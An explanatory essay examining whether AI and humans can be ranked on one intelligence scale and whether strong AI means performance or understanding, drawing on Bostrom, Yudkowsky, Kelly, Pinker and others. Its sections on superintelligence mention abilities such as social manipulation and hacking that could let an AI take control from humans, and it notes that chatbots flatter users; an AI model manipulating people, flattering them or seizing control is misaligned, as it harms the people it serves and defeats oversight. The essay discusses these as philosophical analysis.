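# Is Intelligence a Single Scale, and Does Strong AI Mean Performance or Understanding?

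## What the two disputes are about

People who discuss artificial intelligence (AI) usually compare it with human ability. They commonly picture AI systems starting below human level, reaching it and then passing it, and they call a system "strong" once it reaches that level. Two disputes concern this picture. The first is whether AI systems and people can be placed on a single scale of intelligence. The second is whether kinds of AI should be distinguished mainly by how well they perform or by whether they understand the problems they solve.

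### A chess engine, a language model and an adult

Suppose we give the same three tests to a chess engine (a program that only plays chess), an ordinary adult, and GPT-6 Astra, a language model (a program that is trained on large amounts of text and answers in words). OpenAI launched Astra in September 2026 and has since released the successor described in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The tests are a game of chess, some graduate-level science questions, and a visual puzzle that none of the three has seen before.

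The engine wins easily at chess. Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, call modern engines superhuman and put the median human grandmaster at 2730 on the rating scale of the chess site Lichess. Astra has a rating of 1996 after 61 games on a small public leaderboard, ChessBenchLLM's *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*. That rating is uncertain because the same leaderboard lists an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at 1587, while Bhaskar and colleagues measured it at 2071. The adult is still far below Astra. *LLM CHESS* (2025) describes a rating of about 758 as only slightly above the average, and many adults do not play at all.

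The engine cannot take the science test because it outputs only moves and the odds of winning, drawing or losing. Language models could answer PhD-level questions by late 2025, according to Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*. An adult without a science degree would mostly be guessing.

The puzzle comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of small turn-based games without instructions, in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. The engine cannot play these games either. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, reports that Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9% when the software also preserved its hidden reasoning from one turn to the next. In the second set-up, it needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of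 levels.

That baseline slightly overstates how well people do. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, whom it did not select for puzzle skill, but it took the median number of actions only among those who finished each level. The often-repeated claim that humans solve 100% of the games is also about people as a group. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that at least two people beat each game, but while ten out of ten solved one of them, only six out of twelve solved another, so a given adult would probably fail a few.

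It isn't clear which of the three is the most intelligent. The engine is unbeatable at one task but can't do the others. Astra beats the adult on all three tasks under the more generous puzzle set-up, but three tasks are not many, and the adult can also do things they don't cover, such as threading a needle.

Which of them, if any, understands what it is doing? The engine plays better than any human but cannot give a reason for its moves. Astra can give reasons when asked, but for moves that the engine would refute. The adult plays worst of the three but can probably explain what the game is for and what it means to lose.

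### Ranking and understanding

The first dispute is over the *linear model of intelligence*, the view that every intelligent being has a place, at least roughly, on one scale from less to more intelligent. The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) name and reject this view in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. It is still a natural way to think. For example, PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported that "the frontier" had changed hands, and its evidence was a single score of 65 for Claude Fable 5.2 on an index that combines many tests. People who accept the linear model think such a number roughly measures something real. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reply that the number depends on which tasks are included and how much each one counts, and that no choice of tasks and weights is the correct one. If systems that are good at one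 task are reliably good at the others, the weights hardly affect the ranking; otherwise, the weights decide it.

The second dispute is about what the ranking, or any other classification, should track. Under the *performance criterion*, we sort AI systems by what they can do, whatever goes on inside them, and under the *understanding criterion*, by whether they grasp the problems they solve. The difference matters partly because a high score can come from something other than understanding. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported that in early 2026 the model Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar puzzle game with the help of hand-written software, and 0% on an unfamiliar one. Astra has since beaten that result while writing itself compact notes on the objects and rules of each game, which looks much more like understanding, though ARC Prize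 still puts the word "understands" in quotation marks.

Chess gives a clearer example of a system that does well by one criterion and poorly by the other. Bhaskar and colleagues connected a small language model to the internal representations of a chess engine and trained the combination, called QUEEN, to explain its own moves. QUEEN reached a rating of 2697, more than 600 points above GPT-5.6 Sol. They then had a language model grade the explanations from 1 to 5 for how soundly they used chess concepts such as forks and pins. QUEEN got 2.76 and GPT-5.6 Sol got 3.61. The grader was GPT-5.6 Sol itself, which might have favoured its own explanations, but it also gave 3.30 to Gemini 3.1 Pro, a rival company's model. The strongest player of the three therefore got the lowest grade for explaining the ideas behind its moves. Someone who holds the performance criterion will say that QUEEN is simply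 better at chess and worse at commentary, while someone who holds the understanding criterion will ask whether the bad commentary reveals something about the good moves.

Both disputes affect what it means to call one AI system "stronger" than another. If the linear model is right, the stronger system is the one higher on the scale. Otherwise, we can't say whether the engine is stronger than Astra in performance until we specify the task. Understanding can then look like an attractive alternative criterion for strong AI, because it seems we can ask the same question of every system.

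Understanding may be as hard to put on a single scale as performance is, since a system might understand chess but not chemistry. Even a single scale would not end the second dispute, because someone could accept the ranking and still hold that the top-ranked system understands nothing.

The suspicion on both sides also has a history. After the IBM computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, chess lost much of its standing as a sign of thought. According to Scientific American's summary of his view, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter argues that people redefine "real intelligence" after such defeats to keep humans special. A defender of the understanding criterion can answer that Deep Blue showed that a machine can win at chess without understanding.

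### Orders and dominance

A *total order* ranks any two things. Height gives a total order of people, since for any two people, either one is taller or they are equally tall. A *partial order* leaves some pairs unranked. Boxes form a partial order under "fits inside", because a long flat box and a tall narrow one may each be too big to fit inside the other. The linear model requires at least a rough total order of intelligent beings.

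One system *dominates* another if it is at least as good at every task and better at at least one. An adult who beats a child at both arithmetic and spelling dominates the child on those two tasks. Dominance gives a partial order without weighting the tasks, so nobody has to decide how much chess counts relative to chemistry.

Astra dominates the ordinary adult on the three tasks above, with the 99.9% puzzle set-up. The engine does not dominate either of them, and neither dominates the engine. If needle-threading is added as a fourth task, Astra no longer dominates the adult. Adding tasks can end dominance, but once each of two systems beats the other at some task, adding more cannot make either one dominant.

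The choice of set-up also matters, a point OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already made about GPT-5.6 Sol in July. Astra's 62.7% in the plainer set-up does not show how it compares with a typical adult, because ARC Prize's figures do not include a single typical person's overall score. A score reflects both the model and the software around it, so people have to agree on which software is fair before they can ask who dominates whom.

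Pairs of language models can be unranked as well. On Arena, a site where users vote blind between answers from two models, Gemini 4 Argon led the overall list in mid-October 2026 and Claude Opus 5.5 came second. Opus 5.5 led the list for building web pages, where Argon was not in the top three, so neither model dominates the other in these votes. ITHome's *Arena 公布 2026 年第 42 周 AI 大模型周榜* (2026), which reported the figures, cautions that the votes show what users like, not ability as such.

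### Scales, and why "linear" is not about speed

An *ordinal scale* ranks things by how much of something they have, without measuring the gaps between them. Finishing places in a race are ordinal because the runner in second place may have lost by a step or by a minute. An *interval scale* also measures the gaps. Temperature in Celsius is an interval scale, since the difference between 10 and 20 degrees is the same as the difference between 20 and 30.

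Chess ratings are meant to be an interval scale. A gap of a given size predicts the same average result wherever it falls on the scale. For the gap between QUEEN and GPT-5.6 Sol, Bhaskar and colleagues give an expected win rate of 97.4%. The ratings have no meaningful zero (GPT-4 Turbo is rated −209 on ChessBenchLLM), so it would be a mistake to call a player rated 2000 twice as good as one rated 1000.

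The "linear" in "linear model" refers to the line on which we rank beings, not to a steady pace of AI progress. As Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out, someone who predicts an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems design better AI systems ever faster, is relying on the linear model. Such a forecast plots intelligence against time, which is possible only if intelligence can be ordered from lower to higher.

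The forecast requires more than an order. Suppose a line of AI systems scores 1, 2, 4 and 8 in successive years, which looks like exponential growth. If the scale is only ordinal, we can relabel those scores 1, 2, 3 and 4 without changing their order, and the growth becomes steady. Saying that intelligence is growing exponentially requires at least an interval scale, and saying that it has doubled also requires a true zero. Somebody who rejects the linear model can still agree that AI is improving very fast at each of a thousand separate tasks. But they cannot add those improvements up into growth of one quantity called intelligence without first choosing a way to add them.

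### Benchmarks and kinds of AI

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of test tasks on which researchers score AI systems. Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025), for example, consists of 100 computer-generated positions, each with a single best move, and a model's score is the share of those moves it finds. Epoch AI also gave five human players twenty puzzles each. A player rated 2035 solved 75% and a player rated 2265 solved 50%. The difference is only about five puzzles, so it may be luck, but it illustrates how two measures, here rating and puzzle score, can rank players differently even within one game.

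*Narrow AI* works only on a restricted range of tasks. Deep Blue and the software of a self-driving car are stock examples. Chilson and Schwitzgebel remark that the car's software could not make a legal chess move even if someone held the board up to its camera.

*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) usually means AI about as capable as humans across most cognitive tasks, such as a program that could learn and do the work of an accountant, a translator or a physicist about as well as people in those jobs. Definitions differ enough that a model can count as AGI under one and not under another. OpenAI's charter speaks of "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and at Astra's launch the company's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters "Welcome to the AGI era" (Franzen, 2026, *'Welcome to the AGI era'*). ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to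 acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and it did not consider Astra's near-perfect score on its own test enough to call the model AGI.

Philosophers also disagree about the definition. In Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, one philosopher responded to the claim that current language models already qualify, complaining that its proponents had not addressed the idea that general intelligence requires agency and autonomy. A commenter on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports (2026) objected to starting from what a system can do because, in the commenter's view, this invites the same objection as the Turing test, which a machine passes if a judge exchanging text messages with it cannot tell it from a person.

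The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines *superintelligence* as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. There is no agreed example, but a system far better than the best humans at physics, law, strategy and persuasion would be a candidate. Superintelligence is easier to define without a single scale than AGI is, because being better at virtually everything is close to dominance, which doesn't require weighting different abilities. AGI is harder to define this way because being as good as humans at most things requires a count of things, and the count depends on how finely they are divided.

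"Strong AI" can mean AI that matches or exceeds human performance across many tasks. The philosopher John Searle used the term for the thesis that a suitably programmed computer literally has a mind and understands.

Understanding a problem means, roughly, grasping how it works well enough to see why an answer is right and what would change if the problem did. Consciousness is having experiences, such as feeling pain or seeing red, and it is an open question whether a system could understand something without being conscious. A being has moral status if its interests count for their own sake, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel warn that an AI system's intelligence may be a poor guide to its moral status.

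## The single scale of intelligence and its defenders

Critics of the linear model usually have in mind the mathematician I. J. Good, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Bostrom, who all wrote about machines far more intelligent than people. Only some of their arguments depend on intelligence being a single scale, and these are easy to confuse with the others.

### Good's ultraintelligent machine

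Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". This definition requires the machine to outperform every person by a wide margin at every intellectual activity, but it includes no scale of intelligence.

Good argues that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than any person can. Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* reprints a longer passage, in which he concludes that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind. He adds that we would never need to invent anything else, provided the machine is docile enough to tell us how to control it.

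The first step compares machines and people at one task, which we can do without ranking minds in general. The explosion also requires that the better machines be better at designing machines in particular, and that the gains not shrink too fast. For example, if each generation improves design ability by half as much as the one before, the gains are 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, and their total stays below 2 however many generations follow.

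Thorstad (2022) argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that gains will probably shrink because good ideas become harder to find. For example, he notes that US regulators approved over forty new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. He grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent concept, so his objection would stand even if the linear model were right.

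### Yudkowsky's line from mouse to Einstein

Yudkowsky (2006), in a draft chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, wrote that the range from "village idiot" to Einstein fits into "a small dot on the range from amoeba to human". He distinguished two meanings of intelligence. One is g, a statistical summary of how people differ on mental tests, and he compared these differences to a few millimetres among a species of giants. The other is the capacity, shared by all humans, to handle tasks that no other species can. He thought that people who hear "superintelligence" picture an unusually bookish person, when they should picture something that compares to humans as humans compare to other animals.

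Two years later, Yudkowsky drew the picture as a line in *My Childhood Role Model*, an essay in the online collection Read the Sequences. In the everyday version, the village idiot is at the left end and Einstein at the right. In his version, a mouse, a chimp, the village idiot and Einstein are all near the left, and the line continues far beyond them. He explains that the idiot and Einstein are almost at the same point because their brains have the same parts and differ only by minor "tweaks", while a chimp's brain differs from both by much more. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the diagram at a 2006 conference and objected that Einstein belonged "way off on the right".

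A commenter on Overcoming Bias, the blog where the essay first appeared, pointed out that a mouse also has a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, so by that measure the mouse and Einstein are close together too. The order of the points on the line is supposed to reflect intelligence, but Yudkowsky justifies their spacing by similarity of design. Brains with similar designs could still differ widely in intelligence, since a small change to a brain might make a large difference to what it can do.

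It is also unclear how Yudkowsky's line fits with his view of possible minds. In the 2006 chapter, he describes a vast space of them, in which two AI designs might be less alike than a person and a petunia. The chapter does suggest a way to get a scale from this space. He describes intelligent systems as "optimization processes" that hit small targets among many possibilities, so we could try scoring a system by how small a target it can hit. A system that reliably finds an option in the top 1/1,024 has in effect halved the set of options ten times. But a chess engine might score very highly on chess positions and zero on recipes, so this gives a separate scale for each kind of task, with no obvious way to combine them.

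### Bostrom's baseline and his three kinds of superintelligence

Bostrom's short essay *Superintelligence* (2009) required a superintelligence to outperform the best human brains "in every significant cognitive domain". The definition in his 2014 book of the same title covers virtually all domains, and Wilks (2019) notes that Bostrom concedes it is vague. Both definitions, like Good's, are close to dominance.

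Bostrom then describes three kinds of superintelligence, summarised in *Superintelligence 5*, a set of reading-group notes on the book. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects and is especially good at tasks that divide into parallel parts. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that humans cannot do in practice, much as humans can do tasks that other animals cannot.

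These three kinds are hard to see as different amounts of one thing. The notes give the example of looking up a fact on the internet. Someone working at ten times normal speed would find it ten times faster, while ten people searching together would be only a bit faster than one. It isn't obvious what ten times the quality would mean. Bostrom accepts that the three kinds differ in "direct reach", the tasks each is good at, but argues that they have the same "indirect reach" because each could eventually build the others. That makes them equal in the long run, but at any given moment one may be ahead on some tasks and behind on others.

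Bostrom does place intelligence on a single line when he asks how fast a machine might become superintelligent, the subject of *Superintelligence 6*. He marks a "human baseline" on a chart, roughly the intellectual ability of a typical adult with the information and tools available in a developed country, and considers how long a machine would take to rise from there. Thorstad reports that in one of Bostrom's models, which treats intelligence as a quantity, the first doubling takes 7.5 months, but intelligence has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and heads for infinity at 18. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* objects that Bostrom moves between three conceptions of intelligence, including the ability to do most human cognitive tasks and a quantity on a single dimension.

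Bostrom stops using a single scale when he discusses what such a machine could do. He remarks that if we learned that an AI had an IQ of 6,455, we would still have no idea what it could achieve. *Superintelligence 8* instead lists particular abilities an AI could have: strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research, making money and improving its own intelligence. Bostrom allows that an AI's mix of skills may be very unlike a person's. He therefore asserts only a rough ranking, although his growth model requires more than that.

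### Four claims about how minds compare

These texts, and the arguments over them, involve four different claims.

The *interval claim* is that there is a scale on which the gaps between minds have definite sizes. In a passage that Thorstad quotes, the philosopher David Chalmers relies on this claim when he imagines a machine at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

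The *order claim* is only that we can rank any two minds by intelligence and that the ranking reflects something real about them. The second part matters because anyone can produce a ranking by adding up test scores. Chilson and Schwitzgebel dispute this claim by arguing that no choice of tasks and weights is the correct one.

The *correlation claim* is that minds that are good at some things tend to be good at others. If so, a rough ranking works most of the time.

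The *dominance claim* is that AI could become better than humans at all the tasks that matter, whether or not there is a scale.

Each claim requires weaker assumptions about how minds compare than the one before it. But the dominance claim is also about what AI could become, so it could be false even if a perfect scale existed, because humans might be near the top of that scale.

The dominance claim could also be true without any scale. Suppose Anna scores 2 in mathematics and 8 in persuasion, Ben scores 5 in both, and Carla scores 8 in mathematics and 2 in persuasion. Among these three, whoever is better at one skill is worse at the other, so there is no sensible way to rank them. A machine that scores 9 in both skills still dominates all of them.

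### Kelly's many dimensions

*The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (The Technium, 2017), by the technology writer Kevin Kelly, criticises the scale. Kelly compares Bostrom's graph to a decibel meter, which measures only loudness, and to the old ladder of evolution, which placed fish below mammals and mammals below humans. Biologists gave up the ladder because every living species has an equally long history of successful reproduction. Kelly thinks we should give up the ladder of minds too. He asks the reader to rank eight animals by intelligence, including a parrot, an octopus, a blue whale and a gorilla, and notes that nobody has a measurement for this. A squirrel can remember where it put thousands of acorns, which no human could, but is unimpressive at other mental tasks.

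Kelly's conclusion that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept doesn't follow. The example of Anna, Ben and Carla has two dimensions, and "better than all three at both" is still clear. Kelly's examples count against the order claim and, less decisively, against the correlation claim.

Another of his arguments does threaten the dominance claim. He predicts that "no one entity will do all we do better", because engineering always involves trade-offs and specialised tools outperform general-purpose ones. He points out that machines as a group have outdone human bodies at running, lifting and cutting, but after two hundred years of industry no single machine beats an average person at every physical task.

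The trade-off is real, but it applies to general systems competing with specialists, not with humans. To dominate humans, a general system has to beat them at every task, which it can do even if a specialist beats it at each one. Astra loses to the chess engine, as Kelly would expect, but still beats the ordinary adult.

Dominance could also come from a program that passes each task to whichever specialist machine is best at it. If every task has a specialist that beats people at it, the combination beats people at everything. The program would have to recognise what kind of task it faced and break up tasks that mix several kinds, and this may be what is hard to automate. Kelly's comparison with industrial machines is therefore some evidence that dominance takes a long time, but it doesn't show that dominance is impossible.

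### Pinker and Aaronson

The psychologist Steven Pinker made a related case in 2022. His exchange with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson appears in Aaronson's *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!* It began with a challenge from the blogger Sarah Constantin, who asked why, since Pinker defends g as a real and useful measure of differences between people, it shouldn't make sense to extend it some way beyond the cleverest human.

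Pinker answered that g is irrelevant to AI. It exists only because people's scores on different tests correlate, and it covers only the narrow range in which humans differ. He compared it to a consumer magazine's overall rating of cars. Cars with powerful engines may also tend to have good sound systems, but the rating doesn't explain how an engine works, and no engineer could use it to design a "supervehicle". He also pointed out that by the 1970s simple programs could recall strings of digits far better than any human, and that early AI programs did well on other parts of IQ tests, but that these programs were no closer to curing cancer.

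Much of this agrees with Yudkowsky, who sixteen years earlier had warned against confusing g with general intelligence. Pinker's objection is therefore strong against anyone who extrapolates IQ scores, which Yudkowsky and Bostrom don't do.

Pinker went further and compared superintelligence to Superman's powers. He argued that we can list the powers and would recognise someone who had them, but no single physiology called "superpower" produces them all. We will also almost certainly never meet such a person, in his view. Aaronson replied that this makes superintelligence unlikely but not incoherent, and he offered two descriptions of it.

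His first was a being that exceeds the mathematician John von Neumann in understanding and insight by as much as von Neumann exceeded an average person. This compares the sizes of two gaps, so it depends on the interval claim, and Pinker could fairly ask what makes the gaps equal. His second was a world in which devices are much better than we are at everything important that we can do. This depends only on the dominance claim. Aaronson argued that physics doesn't rule out such a world, since the width of the birth canal and the body's energy budget limited the human brain, and evolution did not shape the brain for algebra.

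Pinker still worried that "everything" covers a great many things. Driving is only one of them, yet large companies had failed for years to automate it, and successes came from engineering aimed at that one problem. Aaronson answered by imagining a nineteenth-century sceptic who hears about a single device that sends messages, plays music, keeps accounts and simulates physics. The sceptic would be right that each of these is hard but wrong to conclude that no one device could do them all. The example is a good one because a digital computer can do them all through a single underlying ability, running any program. Pinker doubts that AI has anything comparable.

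### Whether dominance is enough

The 2017 parody *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* applies Kelly's kind of argument to size. AGI Friday's *Does It Matter That Intelligence Isn't One-Dimensional?* quotes the central passage. According to the parody, "human-level largeness" could mean height, volume or weight, people vary on all of these, and there are infinitely many other measures, so every machine we ever build will be bigger than us by some measures and smaller by others. The conclusion is absurd because a container ship is larger than a person by any measure that anybody cares about.

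The parody succeeds against the inference from "many dimensions" to "no machine can be greater", but it doesn't answer the argument that cognitive abilities trade off. A ship can be longer and heavier at the same time, whereas Kelly thinks trade-offs prevent a mind from being better at everything.

*Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It site, the companion to a 2025 book that Yudkowsky co-wrote, answers "No". It grants that intelligence is complicated and that progress may run into bottlenecks. But it argues that animal intelligence isn't a single quantity either, yet there is a clear gap between humans and chimpanzees, and that a similar gap could open between AI and us.

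Humans are not better than chimpanzees at everything, however. A commenter on *Let’s stop making “Intelligence scale” graphs with humans and AI* suggests that a chimp would beat even an athletic person at choosing a safe route through the branches of a forest. AGI Friday faces the same difficulty and argues instead that chimps' advantages stop mattering when humans can irrigate deserts and eradicate diseases, and chimps survive because we let them.

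Because the dominance claim covers only the tasks "that matter", it still requires a choice of tasks, which critics of the scale had objected to. But the choice is less arbitrary here, because it depends on a stated outcome. If someone predicts that AI could take control from humans, the relevant tasks are the ones that decide who has control, and Bostrom's list of six abilities is an attempt to name them. A prediction that AI will replace accountants would need a different list. We don't need to weight the items on either list if the AI is ahead on all of them.

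Some forecasts assume even less, since a system that is bad at several items on the list might still be dangerous if it is good enough at the others. Another commenter, replying to AGI Friday, expects that AI systems will always do some things that look incredibly dumb and are bad for them. The commenter also expects them to learn to avoid those situations, as people turn on the light when they enter a dark room, and thinks the risk would remain but look weirder than most people imagine.

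So the defenders are right that a forecast of superintelligence doesn't need a single scale. But they still need a reason to expect dominance, and the usual one is that AI scores keep going up. In giving that reason, they often reintroduce the scale without noticing. An index that averages ten tasks can double because nine of them improved enormously, even if the tenth didn't improve at all. A rising average is good evidence that AI will overtake us at everything only if abilities rise together, which is the correlation claim applied to AI.

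Another argument doesn't depend on correlation. *Superintelligence 8* suggests that an AI that is very good at AI research might use that skill to build the ones it lacks, including social skills. The forecast then depends on whether one ability can produce the others. Thorstad notes that Chalmers's work may allow the whole argument for an intelligence explosion to proceed without general intelligence. This is roughly Good's argument, and it faces the same question about shrinking gains.

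### What still depends on the scale

If intelligence is a single scale, an AI that improves steadily from below human level to above it must pass through human level. People therefore expect a stage at which AI is about as capable as a person, and some expect it to resemble a person at that stage. With two dimensions, this stage may never occur. If humans score 10 in both mathematics and practical sense, an AI might start at 1 in both, climb to 30 in mathematics while still at 1 in practical sense, and only then rise to 30 in practical sense. It would go from worse than humans at both to better at both without ever having roughly human ability in both at the same time.

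Even so, the line might be an acceptable simplification if AI overtook humans quickly. One person who replied to the post against intelligence graphs accepts that AI abilities are uneven but expects AI to go from worse than humans at almost everything to better at almost everything in under five years. If that happened, a chart covering several decades could show it as a single crossing. But the length of the crossing depends on which abilities we count. If we include chess, it began no later than 1997. The post's author holds that one dimension would be the wrong way to describe AI even if it did surpass human abilities broadly in a short time. This position is consistent, because AI could surpass humans broadly without intelligence being a single scale.

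Distances on these graphs also lose their meaning without an interval scale. The short gap between the village idiot and Einstein could represent a small difference in brain design, a small difference in ability, or a short time between building AI that matches one and AI that matches the other. Yudkowsky argued that the difference in brain design is small, but many readers thought he was predicting a short time. AI systems then took years to move through the human range. Yudkowsky has since conceded that he underestimated how long this would take, though he insists that it was less than 7% of AI's 75-year history. This concession doesn't affect his claim about brain design.

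Growth curves have the same problem. Relabelling an ordinal scale can put a ceiling on growth even in Bostrom's model, where intelligence grows towards infinity. Replacing every score *x* with *x*/(*x* + 1) keeps all systems in the same order, but a score of 1 becomes 0.5, a score of 1,000 becomes about 0.999, and no finite score reaches 1. A machine that grows from 1 towards infinity on the old scale climbs only from 0.5 towards 1 on the new one, so the same machine's score never doubles.

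*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) distinguishes growth that would reach infinity at a definite date from growth that is faster than exponential but never would, and finds the first harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest. If the measure of intelligence is only ordinal, this distinction depends on the labels, since neither kind would reach infinity after the relabelling above. A forecaster can avoid this problem by choosing a quantity with real units, such as the hours a system needs to complete a fixed research project. Halving those hours means the same thing whatever we think about intelligence, but it measures progress only on that project and similar ones, not how the system compares with a person in general.

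## The argument that no single ranking is natural

The time a system takes on one project measures only its ability at that kind of work. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that combining many such measures into one number requires choices that someone else could reasonably make differently. They start from an observation by the philosopher Susan Schneider about recent chatbots.

### Savant systems

*From LLMs to the Global Brain* (Schneider, 2024) calls chatbots such as GPT-4 *savant systems* because they far exceed people at some tasks and have serious deficits at others. GPT-4 scored in the 99th percentile on the verbal part of the SAT, a US college admission test, and chatbots could already write ten pages in seconds. But they also made up facts and told users what they wanted to hear. Telling users what they want to hear may result more from training than from a lack of ability, but making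 up facts makes a system worse at almost any task that depends on facts.

Schneider uses *strict AGI* for a system whose behaviour on cognitive tasks matches a normal human's. She thinks chatbots already have general intelligence in a looser sense, as dogs and octopuses do, because they combine information from different areas and respond flexibly to new situations. But she doubts that they will ever be strict AGIs, because developers would have to weaken the abilities in which chatbots already surpass us, and have no reason to. If she is right, superintelligence could arrive without a humanlike machine coming first. She therefore prefers the category *hyperintelligence*, which covers both savant systems and superintelligence.

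None of this refutes the linear model. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that a system with a different mix of strengths could still pass the human level on a single scale, just as hikers can reach the three-quarter mark of a mountain by different paths. Their own, more radical claim is that intelligence has no well-defined summit or three-quarter mark.

### The argument step by step

We can set out their argument as four premises and a conclusion:

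1. Intelligence is the capacity to achieve goals in environments by using information.
2. There are very many kinds of goals and environments.
3. No way of dividing these into kinds, or of deciding how much each kind counts, is the correct one.
4. The abilities that different goals and environments require correlate only weakly.
5. Therefore any single number for intelligence is arbitrary and loses a great deal of information.

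The definition in the first premise covers both the skills a system already has and its ability to adapt to new problems. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think nothing settles how much each should count. Someone could instead reject the definition and say that intelligence is whatever causes success at many tasks, not the success itself. Mercury and gas thermometers agree because both respond to temperature, so nobody has to decide how much each type counts. Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept that a single measurable cause would partly solve the problem, but they doubt that one exists.

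Humans, too, can achieve their goals in only a tiny share of possible environments. We would fail in the deep sea or inside a star, and we can't sense electric fields in water or work out a hundred digits of pi in our heads. We would also do poorly on a dolphin's tasks. But the number of goals proves less than it seems to, because we can always divide tasks more finely. Adding numbers below a hundred and adding numbers above a hundred are two tasks, but both probably use the same ability, so a thousand tasks may depend on only a few abilities.

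The argument depends mostly on its premise about weighting. Chilson and Schwitzgebel imagine someone who lists all types of task, gives each a weight, tests a system and combines the results. The formula might even give a low total to any system that is very bad at something important. A system might then have an intelligence of 3.56 according to "Model X", but they say there will always be a "Model Y" that is about as plausible and gives a very different result. Vision illustrates the difficulty. Recognising objects in a cluttered room requires very complex processing, but it isn't clear that this belongs with solving word puzzles. If we leave vision out, we ignore a large part of human cognition, and if we include it, we have to decide whether it counts as one ability or as twenty.

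They support the correlation premise by citing the uneven abilities of animals and the psychologist Howard Gardner's view that people have several distinct kinds of intellectual skill. They state the premise partly as a conditional, saying that a single number loses more information when the correlations are weaker. The charge that the weights are arbitrary also depends on the correlations, since the choice of weights would be harmless if all abilities rose together.

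### Familiar and strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel propose comparing minds by how similar they are to ours instead. A being has *familiar intelligence* to the degree that it thinks like us. It can be familiar outwardly, if it acts as we do in tasks that require intelligence, or inwardly, if it also uses the same mechanisms. The Turing test checks outward familiarity in conversation. *Strange intelligence* is unlike ours. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to be the strangest we have met, because even an octopus, like us, is an animal that has to find food and a mate.

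They admit that these words take humans as the standard, but they prefer this to a false appearance of objectivity. A strange system might be better than we are at most things, so "strange" is not a polite word for "less intelligent". Familiarity also depends on who "we" are. A college student may find a hunter-gatherer's way of thinking less familiar than a neighbour's.

Similarity also has many dimensions, so it has the same weighting problem. One system might reason like a person but perceive very differently, and another might do the reverse. Chilson and Schwitzgebel can accept this more easily than a defender of the linear model, because they need only rough judgements of similarity and don't claim that every pair of minds has a definite order.

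They also predict that AI will probably keep some weaknesses relative to humans as long as its architecture differs from ours. That prediction doesn't follow from the weighting premise, because an AI that was better than humans at every ability would rank above them under any weighting.

### What the weights can change

Suppose we test three AI systems, A, B and C, on programming, customer service and scheduling, and score them in each area by the share of tasks they complete. A is excellent at programming and poor at customer service, while B is more even. C scores higher than both in all three areas.

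| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| Customer service | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.75 |
| Scheduling | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Average with equal weights | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Average with weights 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.84 |
| Average with weights 0.3, 0.5, 0.2 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| Geometric mean | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.79 |

With equal weights, A and B tie. A wins if programming counts for more than customer service, and B wins if it counts for less. The weight of scheduling doesn't affect which one wins, because A and B are equally good at it.

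Even with equal weights, the ranking depends on how we divide the tasks. If we split customer service into phone calls and emails, give each the same scores as before, and weight all four kinds of task equally, A drops to 0.525 and B rises to 0.625. If we split programming in two instead, A leads by 0.675 to 0.575.

The method of combining scores matters even when the weights are equal. The geometric mean multiplies the three scores and takes the cube root, so a single low score reduces it more than it reduces an ordinary average, and B wins. Another rule gives a system credit for a task only if it succeeds on two independent attempts. If each score is the chance of success on one attempt, this rule squares the scores, and A wins by 0.42 to about 0.37. An employer who needs one system to do all three jobs might reasonably prefer the geometric mean, while one who needs reliability might prefer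 to require two successes.

None of this affects C, which ranks first under every set of positive weights because it dominates the other two. Some other comparisons are almost as secure. Suppose D scores 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. It doesn't dominate B, which is better at scheduling, but B has the higher average only if scheduling gets more than half of the total weight. Most people would call D the better system overall without needing to agree on exact weights. The claim that there is always an equally plausible Model Y is therefore too strong if it means that Model Y will reverse any given comparison. Chilson and Schwitzgebel seem to accept this in practice, since they say chess machines are narrower than humans by almost any plausible measure.

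### How rare dominance is

If few pairs of systems were like A and B, the linear model could still work as an approximation. The number of such pairs depends on how many separate abilities there are and how closely they correlate.

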